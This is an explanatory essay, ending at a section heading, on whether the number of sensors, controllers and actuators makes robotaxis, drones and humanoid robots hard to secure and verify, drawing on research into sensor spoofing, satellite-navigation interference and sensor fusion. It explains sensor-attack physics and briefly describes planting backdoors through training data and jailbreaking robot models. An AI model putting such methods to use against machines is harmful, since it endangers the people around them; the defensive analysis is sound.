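# How the number of sensors, controllers and actuators makes autonomous machines hard to secure and verify

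## Sensors, controllers, actuators and the attack surface

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings, uses software to decide what to do, and moves itself or other things. Robotaxis (taxis without a driver), drones and humanoid robots are examples. Each has sensors, which turn light, radio waves, acceleration or touch into data; controllers, the programs that turn the data into commands; and actuators, the motors, brakes and valves that turn commands into physical action. Security researchers study how an outsider could interfere with such machines, and safety engineers study how to show in advance that a machine will work as intended. Both jobs seem harder when a machine has more parts, since any part might fail or let an attacker in, and the parts also affect one another. Researchers disagree about whether the number of parts is what makes these jobs hard.

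### A robotaxi, from camera to brakes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has about 300 of its newest cars in commercial service, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). Each car has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and a set of outside microphones (Waymo, 2024).

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of one of these cars. The cameras record enough colour and shape to distinguish a person from a post or a red light from a green one, but distance has to be inferred from the images. A lidar measures distance directly by sending out a laser pulse and timing its echo. The round trip to the pedestrian takes about 267 billionths of a second. Radar works similarly with radio waves and also measures the object's speed. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that radar keeps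 working in heavy rain, fog and dust in which cameras fail. The microphones mainly detect sirens.

The car also needs to know its own position. Satellite positioning is imprecise and sometimes drops out. Software fills the gaps by using accelerometers and gyroscopes to track the car's movement from its last known position, but the error grows over time. Waymo therefore matches live sensor data against detailed maps made beforehand. The result is a state estimate, which contains the machine's estimated position, speed, orientation and similar quantities. Everything downstream uses this estimate, even when it is wrong.

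Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate or one list of detected objects. The textbook method weights each reading by its precision. Suppose the camera software puts a pedestrian at 44 metres with a typical error of 4 metres, and the lidar puts the same pedestrian at 40 metres with a typical error of 1 metre. Each weight is proportional to the inverse square of the error, so the lidar counts sixteen times as much as the camera. The fused distance is (44 + 16 × 40) / 17, or about 40.2 metres, so the camera barely affects the result. Waymo's cars use learned networks instead of a fixed formula, and Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a custom chip that fuses raw sensor data before the main computer works on it. Any fusion method, learned or fixed, raises the question of which sensor dominates the result.

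Detection turns the fused data into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian and a parked van. Tracking links these detections over time, so that repeated sightings of the pedestrian are treated as one moving person. Prediction extends each track a few seconds ahead, usually as several possible paths. Planning then picks a trajectory for the car, which here means slowing down and perhaps shifting left, and the last stage turns that trajectory into steering and braking commands.

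That last stage needs a control loop, the repeated cycle of measuring, comparing with a goal, commanding an actuator and measuring again. The car can't simply apply a fixed brake pressure and hope, because the same pressure slows a full car on a wet road less than an empty car on a dry one. So the controller subtracts the measured speed from the planned speed to get an error, *e*, and computes a brake command from it. One classic rule, which Neupane, Mitra and colleagues (2023), in *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics*, list among the standard methods, is proportional-integral-derivative control:

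command = *K*₁ × *e* + *K*₂ × (the sum of *e* over time) + *K*₃ × (the rate at which *e* is changing)

The constants *K* set how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, to an error that has persisted, and to one that is growing or shrinking. The loop corrects well for unexpected conditions such as the wet road, but it has no defence of its own against a false measurement. If the speed reading is 3 metres per second too low, the controller will bring the reading to the planned value and leave the car going 3 metres per second too fast, while the software calculates an error of zero.

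### Loops inside loops

PX4, an open-source autopilot used in drones, divides control into three jobs. An estimator computes the drone's state from sensor readings, a controller compares that state with a target (the setpoint) and outputs a correction, and a mixer translates the correction into commands for individual motors. In a drone with several rotors, the controllers form a chain, as shown in PX4's *Controller Diagrams*.

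A rotor drone's controllers form a chain in which each one's output is the next one's setpoint. If the drone is hovering 2 metres short of its target point, the position controller multiplies the 2 metres by a constant and commands a velocity, say 2 metres per second forward. The velocity controller compares this with the estimated velocity and commands an acceleration. The drone can only accelerate forward by leaning, so the software converts the acceleration into a tilt and a total thrust; 1 metre per second squared needs a lean of about 6 degrees. The attitude controller compares this tilt with the estimated tilt and commands a rate of rotation. The innermost controller compares that rate with the gyroscope reading and commands a twisting force, which the mixer produces by speeding up the rear motors and slowing the front ones.

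The inner loops must run faster because each outer loop relies on the one inside it having roughly reached its setpoint. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of research on sensor attacks, give 400 cycles a second for PX4's low-level stabilisation and 100 to 250 for the controllers that follow the path. According to PX4's documentation, most motion-sensor drivers sample 1,000 times a second and publish 250 times, while the mission-planning part runs much slower. Because of this spread, a disturbance lasting a hundredth of a second spans only a cycle or two of the path-following controllers but four cycles of the stabilisation loop.

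The loops also aren't independent, because they take their estimates from a common source. PX4's modules run in a single memory space and exchange messages over a shared bus that any module can read. PX4's developers say the real system has many more connections than their architecture diagram shows.

### One network in place of many modules

In the modular designs above, each stage has its own job and passes a readable result to the next. A vision-language-action model is instead a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. *Helix*, from the American humanoid robot maker Figure, introduced one that moved a robot's whole upper body, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* extended the control to the legs. The inputs are head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and joint positions, and the outputs are targets for every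 joint. The design does not require an intermediate list of objects or set of predicted paths that an engineer could inspect.

What Figure calls a single neural system has three layers that run at different speeds, much as the drone's loops do. A slow network interprets the scene and the instruction. A faster one sets joint targets 200 times a second. A third, with 10 million parameters (numbers set during training), keeps the robot balanced and drives the joints 1,000 times a second. Figure trained the third network on more than 1,000 hours of human motion and used it to replace 109,504 lines of hand-written code. It isn't obvious whether this makes the robot easier to check. The code was long, but a reviewer could work out what any one line did, which nobody can do for a parameter.

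Waymo's actual design is somewhere in the middle, so the walk-through above is a simplification. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that pass learned lists of numbers to one another, as in a single large network, but also output explicit objects and road layouts. A separate onboard layer uses these objects and layouts to check each trajectory. A vision-language model provides hints about unusual situations, such as a burning vehicle ahead, but Waymo finds such models too slow for real-time control.

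Zhang and colleagues studied 121 papers in detail and assumed the modular design throughout, leaving out end-to-end driving and systems built on large general-purpose models. Much of what researchers know about attacks on sensors therefore concerns an architecture that some manufacturers are partly moving away from.

### How many parts

The Ojai has 23 sensors (13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars), not counting microphones and motion sensors. Waymo's older, less capable Jaguar has 29 cameras. Waymo (2026) credits the reduction partly to a 17-megapixel imager, which lets fewer cameras cover the same surroundings. Waymo compares its computing system to two independent engines that normally share the work, either of which can take over from the other. The few actuators handle propulsion, steering and braking, with a second steering motor and a second braking system as backups.

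Those numbers cover only the driving system, and the car underneath has computers of its own. *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, by Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues, reports that some ordinary cars ended up with more than one hundred computing devices because engineers traditionally wrote each piece of software for its own piece of hardware. Newer designs aim for general-purpose hardware on which makers can replace or move software after the sale. That may well mean fewer computers, but it also means more software that someone can change from outside.

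More of a humanoid robot's complexity is in how it moves. Boston Dynamics unveiled the product version of its Atlas robot in January 2026 (Boston Dynamics, 2026). The sales sheet lists 56 degrees of freedom, meaning 56 independent ways to move, along with all-round cameras and touch sensing in the fingers and palms (Boston Dynamics, 2026). A robotaxi has only a handful of actuators. It is hard to rank the complexity of these machines by counting parts, and a count also leaves out the connections between the parts.

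### Four ways in

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put signals, data or commands in or take them out. For an office computer, these are mostly network connections and the people who use it. An autonomous machine adds its sensors, and an attacker can interfere with some of these without a password, for example by shining a light into a camera. Zhang and colleagues say that relying on many kinds of sensors greatly expands the attack surface.

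Network intrusion is the familiar route of attack. In 2015 researchers remotely took over a Jeep Cherokee while someone was driving it, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Neupane and colleagues trace the weakness to missing code signing, the check that new software comes from the manufacturer. Because the car lacked this check, the researchers could reprogram a chip that passed messages to the rest of the car, and from there send instructions to the steering and brakes. The standard network inside cars, the CAN bus, also has no authentication, so Hamad and colleagues warn that a device on it can pose as the engine controller just by using that controller's identifier.

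An attacker can also spoof a sensor, which means making it report something false by sending it a physical signal, such as a counterfeit satellite signal or a laser pulse timed to look like a lidar echo. Encryption may not prevent this. Hamad and colleagues give the example of keyless car entry, which unlocks the doors when the key is near. Researchers unlocked a car and drove it away by relaying radio signals between the car and a key several hundred metres away. They didn't have to break the cryptography, because the relay passed on genuine messages and only made the key appear to be nearby.

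An attacker can mislead a machine by placing or altering an object in the scene, even when the sensor works perfectly. Neupane and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which researchers subtly altered a speed-limit sign and got Tesla cars to speed up by 50 miles per hour. The camera captured the sign accurately, but the software misread it. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that such manipulations bypass digital defences entirely and can keep working after a software update.

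Tampering with training data differs from the other routes because the attack can be over long before the machine leaves the factory. An attacker who can alter the examples a network learns from can plant a backdoor, a hidden response that stays inactive until a particular input or setting triggers it. Only machines with learned components have this problem. Ma and colleagues distinguish it from jailbreaking, in which an attacker leaves the model unchanged and uses crafted instructions or images to make it break its safety rules while it runs. Jailbreaking doesn't fit clearly into any one of the four routes, since the instruction might arrive over a network or on a sign in front of the camera.

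### Checking the machine

Verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive analysis, that a system meets a stated requirement, whereas testing samples its behaviour. One might verify that a brake controller never commands more than a certain pressure, whatever speed reading it receives. Driving the car for a year without seeing too much pressure would be a test, and it would not cover speed readings that never occurred. Waymo's 200 million miles on the road and 20 billion in simulation are tests in this sense. The company also writes that its onboard layer "verifies" trajectories, but it uses the word more narrowly, for checking one proposed movement at a time while the car drives. A runtime monitor is a simple component that does this job and can override the main controller.

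Backup systems protect less well against attacks than against accidental faults. Waymo's cars have two motion-sensing systems that cross-check each other, and if either develops a fault, the other takes over. Suppose, for illustration, that each fails on one trip in 10,000 and that the failures are independent. Both would then fail on the same trip once in 100 million. That figure no longer applies if an attacker finds a way to disturb both at once. This would be a common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Such failures can also happen through bad luck or oversight, but an attacker deliberately looks for ways to cause them.

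People who work on these machines take roughly four views of the problem. Some think complexity is the weakness. Ma and colleagues come close to this when they argue that small errors grow as they pass around the loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and that steps which are each safe can add up to something unsafe. Others think more sensors make the machine safer because one can cover for another, a view represented by Waymo's engineers, who call multiple kinds of sensor indispensable. A third group has given up on checking everything and wants a small trusted part that can contain whatever the rest does. A fourth thinks ordinary security failures matter more, since the Jeep was compromised through unsigned software rather than a trick on a sensor. These groups disagree on questions that evidence can help answer: whether combining sensors stops an attack that would fool one alone, whether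 a false reading lasts long enough to reach the motors, whether someone who tampers with controllers or actuators can stay hidden, and whether anyone can verify the whole machine or only pieces of it.

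## The view that complexity is itself the weakness

People who hold this view agree that one bad part can wreck a machine, but they worry more that a machine with many interacting parts has weaknesses that nobody will find by inspecting the parts one at a time. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier gave the idea its slogan in a 1999 essay when he called complexity the worst enemy of security. Woods applied the slogan to self-driving cars in *AV complexity is the enemy of security* (2018) and wrote that "complex, novel systems fail in complex and unpredictable ways". The argument usually starts with the sensors, because a machine needs many of them and an outsider can reach them without touching the machine.

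### Inputs that can't check the sender

Most sensors cannot authenticate the signals they receive, whereas a computer on a network can require a password or a digital signature before it acts on a message. A sensor's reading is the same whether a real obstacle or an attacker's laser caused it.

Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, describe the inside of a typical sensor as a row of stages. A transducer turns motion, light or pressure into a weak voltage, an amplifier strengthens it, a filter takes out unwanted frequencies, and a converter measures the voltage at regular intervals and puts out numbers. Each stage works on whatever the stage before it delivers, which Yan and colleagues call a "chain of blind trust". In their notation, stage *i* computes

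*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *n*ᵢ)

where *x* is the legitimate signal and *n* is noise. Engineers usually treat *n* as random, and random noise tends to average out. Yan and colleagues let an attacker choose it, at any stage, and a chosen disturbance doesn't have to average out.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, classify these disturbances by their physics. A microphone is meant to turn audible sound into a recording, and they call any other route from the physical world to its output "out-of-band". The energy may have the right form but be too strong or at the wrong frequency, as when a microphone picks up ultrasound. It may also have the wrong form. A flickering laser beam, for example, can move a microphone's diaphragm by warming it, so that the microphone outputs a sound when there was none. Xiao and colleagues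 distinguish seven forms of energy, which gives 49 possible conversions, and any chain of conversions that ends in an electrical signal might be usable in an attack. A designer would have to consider all of these chains, but the sensor's data sheet typically covers only the intended one.

Motion sensors show how such a chain works. A chip accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs, and a circuit measures how far the mass moves when the machine speeds up or slows down. Like a child on a swing, the mass has a natural (resonant) frequency, at which small regular pushes build up into a large movement. Sound at that frequency shakes the mass while the machine stands still. The shaking is much faster than any real movement of the machine, so the filter ought to remove it, but filters are imperfect and the converter measures the voltage only so many times a second. If it takes *s* samples a second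 and the mass vibrates at frequency *f*, the vibration appears in the data at a false frequency of

|*f* − *k* × *s*|

where *k* is the whole number nearest to *f*/*s*. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the converter takes 200 samples a second and the mass vibrates 5,001 times a second. Then *k* is 25, and the software receives a slow sway of one cycle per second. At exactly 5,000 vibrations a second, every sample catches the mass at the same point of its swing, and the data can show a steady acceleration that isn't happening.

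A lidar is open to false signals simply because its receiver is designed to detect laser pulses. If a pulse from another laser arrives 100 billionths of a second after the lidar fires, a basic lidar will treat it as an echo and report a point 15 metres away, whether or not anything is there. Xiao and colleagues exclude this attack from their framework because the signal is in-band, meaning it is the kind the sensor is designed to receive. They do list randomly varying the pulses as a defence, since this makes a genuine echo harder to imitate.

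Electromagnetic noise gets in through the wiring. Any conductor can act as an antenna, and it works especially well when its length is near a quarter of the wavelength. At 1 gigahertz the wavelength is 30 centimetres, so a wire 7.5 centimetres long picks up the signal well. The radio wave drives a rapidly alternating voltage in the wire. If the amplifier then strengthens the positive and negative swings unequally, it produces a steady offset that later stages can't distinguish from a real reading.

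*PhyFuzz* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such weaknesses in commercial sensors. It adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that involves feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for misbehaviour. The equipment directs sound, laser light or radio waves at a sensor while varying the frequency, strength, phase and modulation. It keeps any signal that causes a new kind of deviation in the sensor's output and tries variations on it. Tests on 13 sensors of 9 types, including accelerometers, gyroscopes, microphones and cameras, revealed 46 vulnerabilities, 6 of them previously undisclosed. For two well-studied motion sensors, the frequencies that worked didn't entirely match those in earlier research, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that production batches differ. If so, the results from testing one unit may not apply to another.

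The figure of 46 needs careful interpretation, though. Zheng and colleagues tested bare sensors from 10 centimetres away. Sound pushed one accelerometer's reading off by 27 per cent of its range, but unamplified radio waves shifted the readings of every sensor except one microphone by less than 5 per cent. They had no significant effect on either gyroscope or on one of the two cameras. Distance also limits attackers. The longest range that Xiao and colleagues found for sound attacks on motion sensors was 7.7 metres, which a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers in about half a second.

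An attacker might get around the distance by using one part of the machine to attack another. In earlier experiments, a device's own speaker played sounds that attacked its microphone. Xiao and colleagues suggest investigating whether a drone's motors could disturb its motion sensors in the same way. This is still only a suggestion, but such an attack would use a connection between the motors and sensors that nobody intended to build.

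### Counting the connections

A machine with *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs of components. A humanoid robot with 56 joint motors, one for each of Atlas's degrees of freedom, plus nine sensors and computers would have 65 components and 2,080 pairs. An engineer who checked one pair an hour would need 52 forty-hour weeks to check every pair. Adding one more component would add 65 pairs, one with each existing component. Some failures need three things to go wrong together, and checking the original robot's 43,680 groups of three would take 21 years at one group an hour.

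These figures overstate the job, probably by a lot. A pair matters only if one component can noticeably affect the other, and in most pairs neither can. If each component exchanges signals, power or force with four others, the robot has 65 × 4 / 2 = 130 connections, and a new component adds four. Engineers divide machines into modules largely to limit connections in this way. The number of connections then grows in proportion to the number of parts rather than to its square.

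The reply is that the wiring diagram leaves out some connections. If 64 of the 65 components draw their power from the remaining one, the diagram shows 64 lines, all to the power supply. But electrical noise on the supply can reach all 64 components at once, so any of the 2,016 pairs they form can go wrong together, though the diagram shows no line between them. Xiao and colleagues point out that backup sensors don't help against noise injected through the power line, because the noise can spread to every copy. A shared clock or software library has the same effect, as does the memory that PX4's modules share. A robot's frame does too, because it carries vibration from the motors to the sensors.

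The number of pairs and the number of lines on the diagram are both poor estimates of the work. An engineer needs to know how many parts depend on the same thing, which can be hard to find out before something goes wrong.

### One false signal, many cockpit systems

Airlines have been finding this out with satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals so that a receiver gets no position, whereas spoofing makes it compute the wrong position or time. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes an increase in both since February 2022, especially near conflict zones.

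Murphy (2026), in *GNSS RFI*, a Boeing presentation on interference with satellite navigation, describes how the satellite receiver's output feeds the inertial navigation system, the autopilot, the flight management computer, the displays, the transponder that broadcasts the aircraft's position to others, and the system that warns pilots of terrain ahead. Some of these systems compare the satellite position with other sensors, but engineers designed those comparisons to handle signal failures, and Murphy describes their effectiveness against spoofing as unquantified. Other systems do little or no checking, and many functions take the time and date from the satellites without a cross-check.

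Counterfeit signals also affect systems that seem to have little to do with navigation. EASA lists wrong wind speeds, errors in fuel calculations, and text messages from air traffic control that the aircraft discards, presumably because the clocks disagree. The most troubling effect is that false positions have set off "PULL UP" terrain alerts at cruising height, and some crews responded with steep climbs that they hadn't coordinated with controllers. EASA adds that alerts about other aircraft rank below a terrain alert. A counterfeit signal can therefore send an airliner climbing through traffic while its traffic warnings have lower priority. Each part of this makes sense separately, since the terrain system correctly compares the position it receives with its map, and a warning about a real mountain should outrank one about another aircraft.

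Disconnecting the bad input isn't easy either. *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* (2024) tells pilots how to stop the flight management computer from using satellite positions, but warns that this won't protect the terrain warning or the weather radar, which use the data independently. *GNSS radio frequency interference and signal manipulation* (2026), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, adds that false satellite data can override more robust sensors, a general problem with sensor fusion.

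Murphy gives figures for how often this happens. Boeing collected reports from 886 aircraft, nearly all of them 777s, mostly between June 2024 and May 2025. Of 305,510 flights, 90,532, or about 30 per cent, had some symptom of satellite interference. Most of these flights lost the signal, which is less deceptive than receiving wrong data. Position errors made up 19 per cent of the affected flights and time or date errors 9 per cent, so roughly one flight in twelve received wrong data. Of the affected flights, 92 per cent recovered before landing. The recovery rate was 94 per cent for lost signals but only 77 per cent for wrong times and dates. This fits the argument about shared dependencies well, since many systems use the time without checking it, although differences between receivers may also explain part of the gap.

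These flights still landed, and EASA doesn't currently regard the interference as an unsafe condition that would justify a mandatory order. Crews can fall back on radio beacons, inertial navigation and air traffic controllers. A robotaxi has no crew, but one that matches its surroundings to a map relies less on satellites. The interference also puts some strain on pilots. A researcher quoted by ABC 17 News in 2026 said about 900 flights a day encounter it, and the president of the pilots' federation told the same outlet that crews may stop trusting their warnings.

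I think the airliner case is good evidence that a single false input can spread widely and combine with reasonable design choices in ways nobody planned. It is weaker evidence that the number of parts caused the problem. Murphy's remedies include authenticated satellite signals, better antennas and better comparison between sensors. None of these requires fewer parts, and some would add more.

### When every part works

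Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, had described this kind of accident long before. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A lamp in the control room indicated only that the command to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Thinking that the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling.

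Perrow blamed two properties of the plant, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators can't see or can't understand in time. Tight coupling means that steps follow quickly in a fixed order, with no slack, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department rarely spreads to another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow thought that serious accidents are "normal" in systems with both properties, meaning inevitable in the long run but not necessarily frequent. He also distrusted added safety devices, because each brings new interactions.

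A drone fits this description well. Its inner loop runs hundreds of times a second, and it can't pause in mid-air while someone works out what is wrong. A robotaxi may be just as complex, but it can usually stop, which gives it more slack. A walking humanoid is closer to the drone, because it falls over if its power is cut. The robotaxi could therefore be the safest of the three on Perrow's account, despite its many parts.

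Schneier's argument is about attackers, and mostly about software. More code means more bugs, and some bugs are security holes. Further weaknesses appear where modules meet, and no one person understands a large system well enough to judge it. Testing also falls behind as settings are added, since ten two-position settings allow 1,024 configurations and thirty allow more than a billion. The defender has to worry about all of them because an attacker needs only one that works.

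In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control rather than of parts. The system didn't enforce some limit needed for safety. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the jolt of the unfolding legs had probably triggered the touchdown sensors. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors had registered a real jolt and the software met its written requirements, but those requirements didn't include a rule to ignore touchdown signals from before the final descent.

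Leveson's account applies directly to a control loop. Every controller works from a model of what it controls, such as a state estimate, and accidents tend to happen when the model doesn't match reality. An analyst using her method examines each command to find when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong moment, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. She is less fatalistic than Perrow, because if accidents come from missing limits, designers can look for those limits and add them.

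Ma and colleagues carry the argument over to machines that take instructions in ordinary language, and they offer four reasons why these are hard to secure:

1. An instruction can make perfect sense and still be physically unsafe, because language says little about force, friction or balance.
2. The same action can have different results in different conditions. A grip that holds a dry glass may drop a wet one, so approving an action once doesn't make it safe the next time.
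3. Errors grow on their way round the loop. The modules rarely tell one another how uncertain they are, so the machine may act boldly when it ought to slow down and look again.
4. Safety doesn't add up, and this goes for layers as well as for steps. Layers that each work correctly can make an unsafe machine.

The fourth is the most important, and Ma and colleagues describe it formally. A top layer picks the goal that best fits the instruction, a planning layer picks the path to that goal with the lowest cost, and a control layer picks the motor commands that best follow the path. Each choice can be the best by its layer's own measure, but no layer measures the overall danger. Information is also lost between layers. Suppose someone asks a robot to carry a pan slowly because the oil in it is hot. The planner may turn this into a path with a speed limit and pass it to the controller without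 the reason. If someone then bumps the robot's arm, the controller may correct the path with a jerk that would be harmless with an empty pan but could spill the hot oil. A safety filter on the motors doesn't solve this, since it can keep every movement within limits while the robot carries out a dangerous plan.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety research on robots and self-driving vehicles. Their central observation is that failures rarely stay in the layer where they begin, so they want engineers to assess security and safety together.

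Yet it isn't clear how much these arguments depend on the number of parts. The first two of Ma and colleagues' reasons would hold for a robot with one camera and one arm. The other two need several layers, but three are enough. Mars Polar Lander was lost because of one kind of sensor and one missing rule. The arguments support the claim that interactions between parts cause accidents that inspecting each part won't reveal, but they don't establish that a machine with 65 components is more dangerous than one with 40.

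### Does complexity predict trouble?

Software researchers have tested something close to Schneier's claim, because code is easy to measure and public databases list its known vulnerabilities. In their first study, *Is Complexity Really the Enemy of Software Security?* (2008), Yonghee Shin and Laurie Williams computed nine measures of complexity for the JavaScript engine in Mozilla's software, including counts of the branches in each function. All nine correlated weakly with security problems, with a coefficient of at most 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

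A larger study in 2011, by Shin, Williams and two colleagues, had more encouraging results. It covered the Firefox browser and a version of the Linux kernel, and added to the complexity measures how often programmers had changed each file and how many had worked on it. Of 28 measures, 24 distinguished vulnerable files from the rest in both projects. Models that combined all three types of measure identified over 80 per cent of the known vulnerable files and wrongly flagged fewer than 25 per cent of the others.

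Vulnerable files are rare, so even a model with those rates could raise many false alarms. If 300 out of 10,000 files were vulnerable, it would catch 240 of them but also flag up to 2,425 harmless ones, so as few as one flagged file in eleven would have a known problem. The model would still help someone decide where to look first. But its performance depends partly on the history of changes, not just on complexity, and a study of Windows Vista by Thomas Zimmermann and colleagues (2010) found that models built on such measures missed most of the vulnerable components.

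Size is a further complication. Longer files have more branches and more room for mistakes, so a complexity measure may only be an indirect count of lines. Khaled El Emam and colleagues showed this in 2001 for ordinary bugs in a large telecommunications program. Several measures of design complexity appeared to predict faults, but the relationship vanished once they accounted for size. If the same is true of vulnerabilities, the measures show only that more code has more vulnerabilities, which is true but less interesting than the claim that interactions cause them.

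Attack-surface metrics measure exposure instead. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing developed the best-known one, published in full in 2011. They count the ways an attacker can exchange data with a program: its callable functions, its communication channels, and the files and other data it shares with the outside. They weight each one by the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort of gaining access. A function that runs with full administrator rights and is open to anyone scores high, while one with few rights that only administrators can call scores low. The total estimates how much an attacker could try if the code has bugs, but it doesn't measure whether the code has any.

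Tamimi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems*, adapted the idea to systems that control physical equipment and tried it on a model of a power grid. They divide the system into trusted and untrusted parts and add up a score for every connection between the two. Each score multiplies exposure by impact, with impact measured in physical terms such as the amount of electricity supply lost. For a communication link,

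exposure = 1 / (1 + *t*)

where *t* is a total of points for encryption, key exchange, message checking and the use of a cable instead of radio. An unprotected radio link has *t* = 0 and an exposure of 1. A cable with the best protection in each category has *t* = 10 and an exposure of about 0.09. A second term covers the program at the trusted end of the link, and there the exposure rises with the number of functions in the program.

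This formula doesn't count connections between trusted parts, so a designer can make the inside of the system far more intricate without changing the total much. It also gives points for protection mostly to cryptography, which does nothing against sound or laser light. A lidar on a well-encrypted cable would get an excellent score, even though an attacker would ignore the cable and aim at the lens. Someone could add a term for physical signals, but they would have to decide how many points a laser attack is worth relative to a missing password, and that choice would largely determine the total.

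Critics of Perrow made much the same complaint. In 1999 the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling precisely enough to be measured, and that his theory explained only a small number of accidents. Perrow had placed industries on his chart by his own judgement. Without a measure fixed beforehand, people may be tempted to call any system complex after it has had an accident.

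How complex a machine seems also depends on what is counted, since the humanoid has many motors and the robotaxi has many sensors. Waymo's newest car has fewer cameras than the older one, but its software isn't necessarily simpler. Woods, who saw complexity as the enemy, wanted makers to strip out unnecessary code, separate the entertainment system from the brakes, and deliver software updates securely. He didn't recommend counting parts, and separating the entertainment system from the brakes removes a connection without removing any parts.

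A better test would compare how often machines fail or are successfully attacked when they do the same job but differ in how many parts they have and how much those parts share. It would also have to account for the benefits of the extra parts. Adding a radar to a car can only increase its attack-surface total, even if the radar exposes false lidar returns.

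## The view that more sensors make a machine safer

Adding a radar to a car gives attackers another target, but it may also make an attack harder. A laser can put a false obstacle into a lidar's data, but it has no effect on a radar and can't create a convincing image of a car in a camera. To make a robotaxi brake for an obstacle that isn't there, an attacker may therefore have to deceive three sensors that work on different physical principles, and make the false object appear in the same place in all of them. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) suggests adding sensors to a machine specifically for security.

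Extra sensors also help when nobody is attacking. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example that low sun can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distance. However, Tesla's engineers think cameras are enough for a car, and researchers have fooled cameras and lidar together in experiments. Supporters of extra sensors can still cite theorems about how many sensors with false readings a machine can tolerate, which makes their case more precise than the case against complexity.

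### Outvoting a false reading

In the simplest case, several sensors measure the same thing. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, Marzullo (1990) has each sensor report an interval instead of a single number. The interval is wide enough to contain the true value whenever the sensor works, so the intervals of all working sensors overlap. The designer decides how many faulty sensors, *f*, the machine should tolerate out of *n*. If no more than *f* sensors are faulty, at least *n* − *f* intervals contain the true value. The method finds the lowest and highest points that lie in at least *n* − *f* intervals and returns everything between them.

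Suppose five sensors measure the distance in metres to the car in front, and the designer has allowed for two of them giving false readings. A point then has to lie in at least three of the five intervals. The table shows the result for three attacks.

| Sensor | Two false (D, E) | Three false (C, D, E) | Two false but close (D, E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 to 21 | 19 to 21 | 19 to 21 |
| B | 19.5 to 21.5 | 19.5 to 21.5 | 19.5 to 21.5 |
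| C | 20 to 22 | 30 to 32 | 20 to 22 |
| D | 30 to 32 | 30 to 32 | 21 to 23 |
| E | 30 to 32 | 30 to 32 | 21 to 23 |
| Result | 20 to 21 | 30 to 32 | 20 to 22 |

In the first attack, only the points from 20 to 21 lie in three intervals, so the two false readings have no influence. A plain average of the five midpoints would have been 24.7 metres, overstating the clear road ahead by about four metres. The software can also identify D and E as false, because their intervals don't overlap the result.

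An attacker who controls a third sensor can make the software report any distance they choose. Here, three intervals overlap from 30 to 32 and only two overlap at the true distance, so the software would flag the two working sensors as faulty. Allowing for three false sensors in advance wouldn't help. Two overlapping intervals would then be enough, and the result would run from 19.5 to 32. That range contains the true distance, but Marzullo points out that the attacker can make it as wide as they like.

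In the last column, the attacker again has only two sensors but uses them more carefully, and the middle of the result moves from 20.5 to 21 metres. This small shift is worrying because both false readings overlap the result, so the software has no reason to suspect them. The damage is limited, because each end of the result has to lie in at least one working sensor's interval. In *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion*, Ivanov, Pajic and Lee study attackers who want to stay unnoticed, and argue that what these attackers can do depends on how much they know about the correct readings. An attacker who guesses wrongly may place the false interval too far out and reveal the attack.

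Past readings help too. If the car in front was 20 metres away a tenth of a second ago, it can't be 30 metres away now. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee (2016), in *Attack-resilient sensor fusion for safety-critical cyber-physical systems*, added past readings to the method and tried it on a real ground robot. They showed that adding them never makes the result less precise.

Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used a computer to check a proof that the interval always contains the true value if no more than *f* sensors are false. He also describes a weakness that matters for control loops: a small change in one reading can change the interval sharply. For example, if four sensors read 0 to 4, 1 to 9, 3 to 7 and 7.1 to 10, and one is allowed to be false, the interval is 3 to 4. If the last reading shifts to 6.9 to 9.8, the interval becomes 3 to 7. A controller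 that steers by the midpoint would react as if the measured value had jumped from 3.5 to 5, and Rushby warns that the jolt could reach the actuators. A later method by Schmid and Schossmaier gives 3 to 7 in both cases, which avoids the jump but is less precise in the first case.

### When the sensors measure different things

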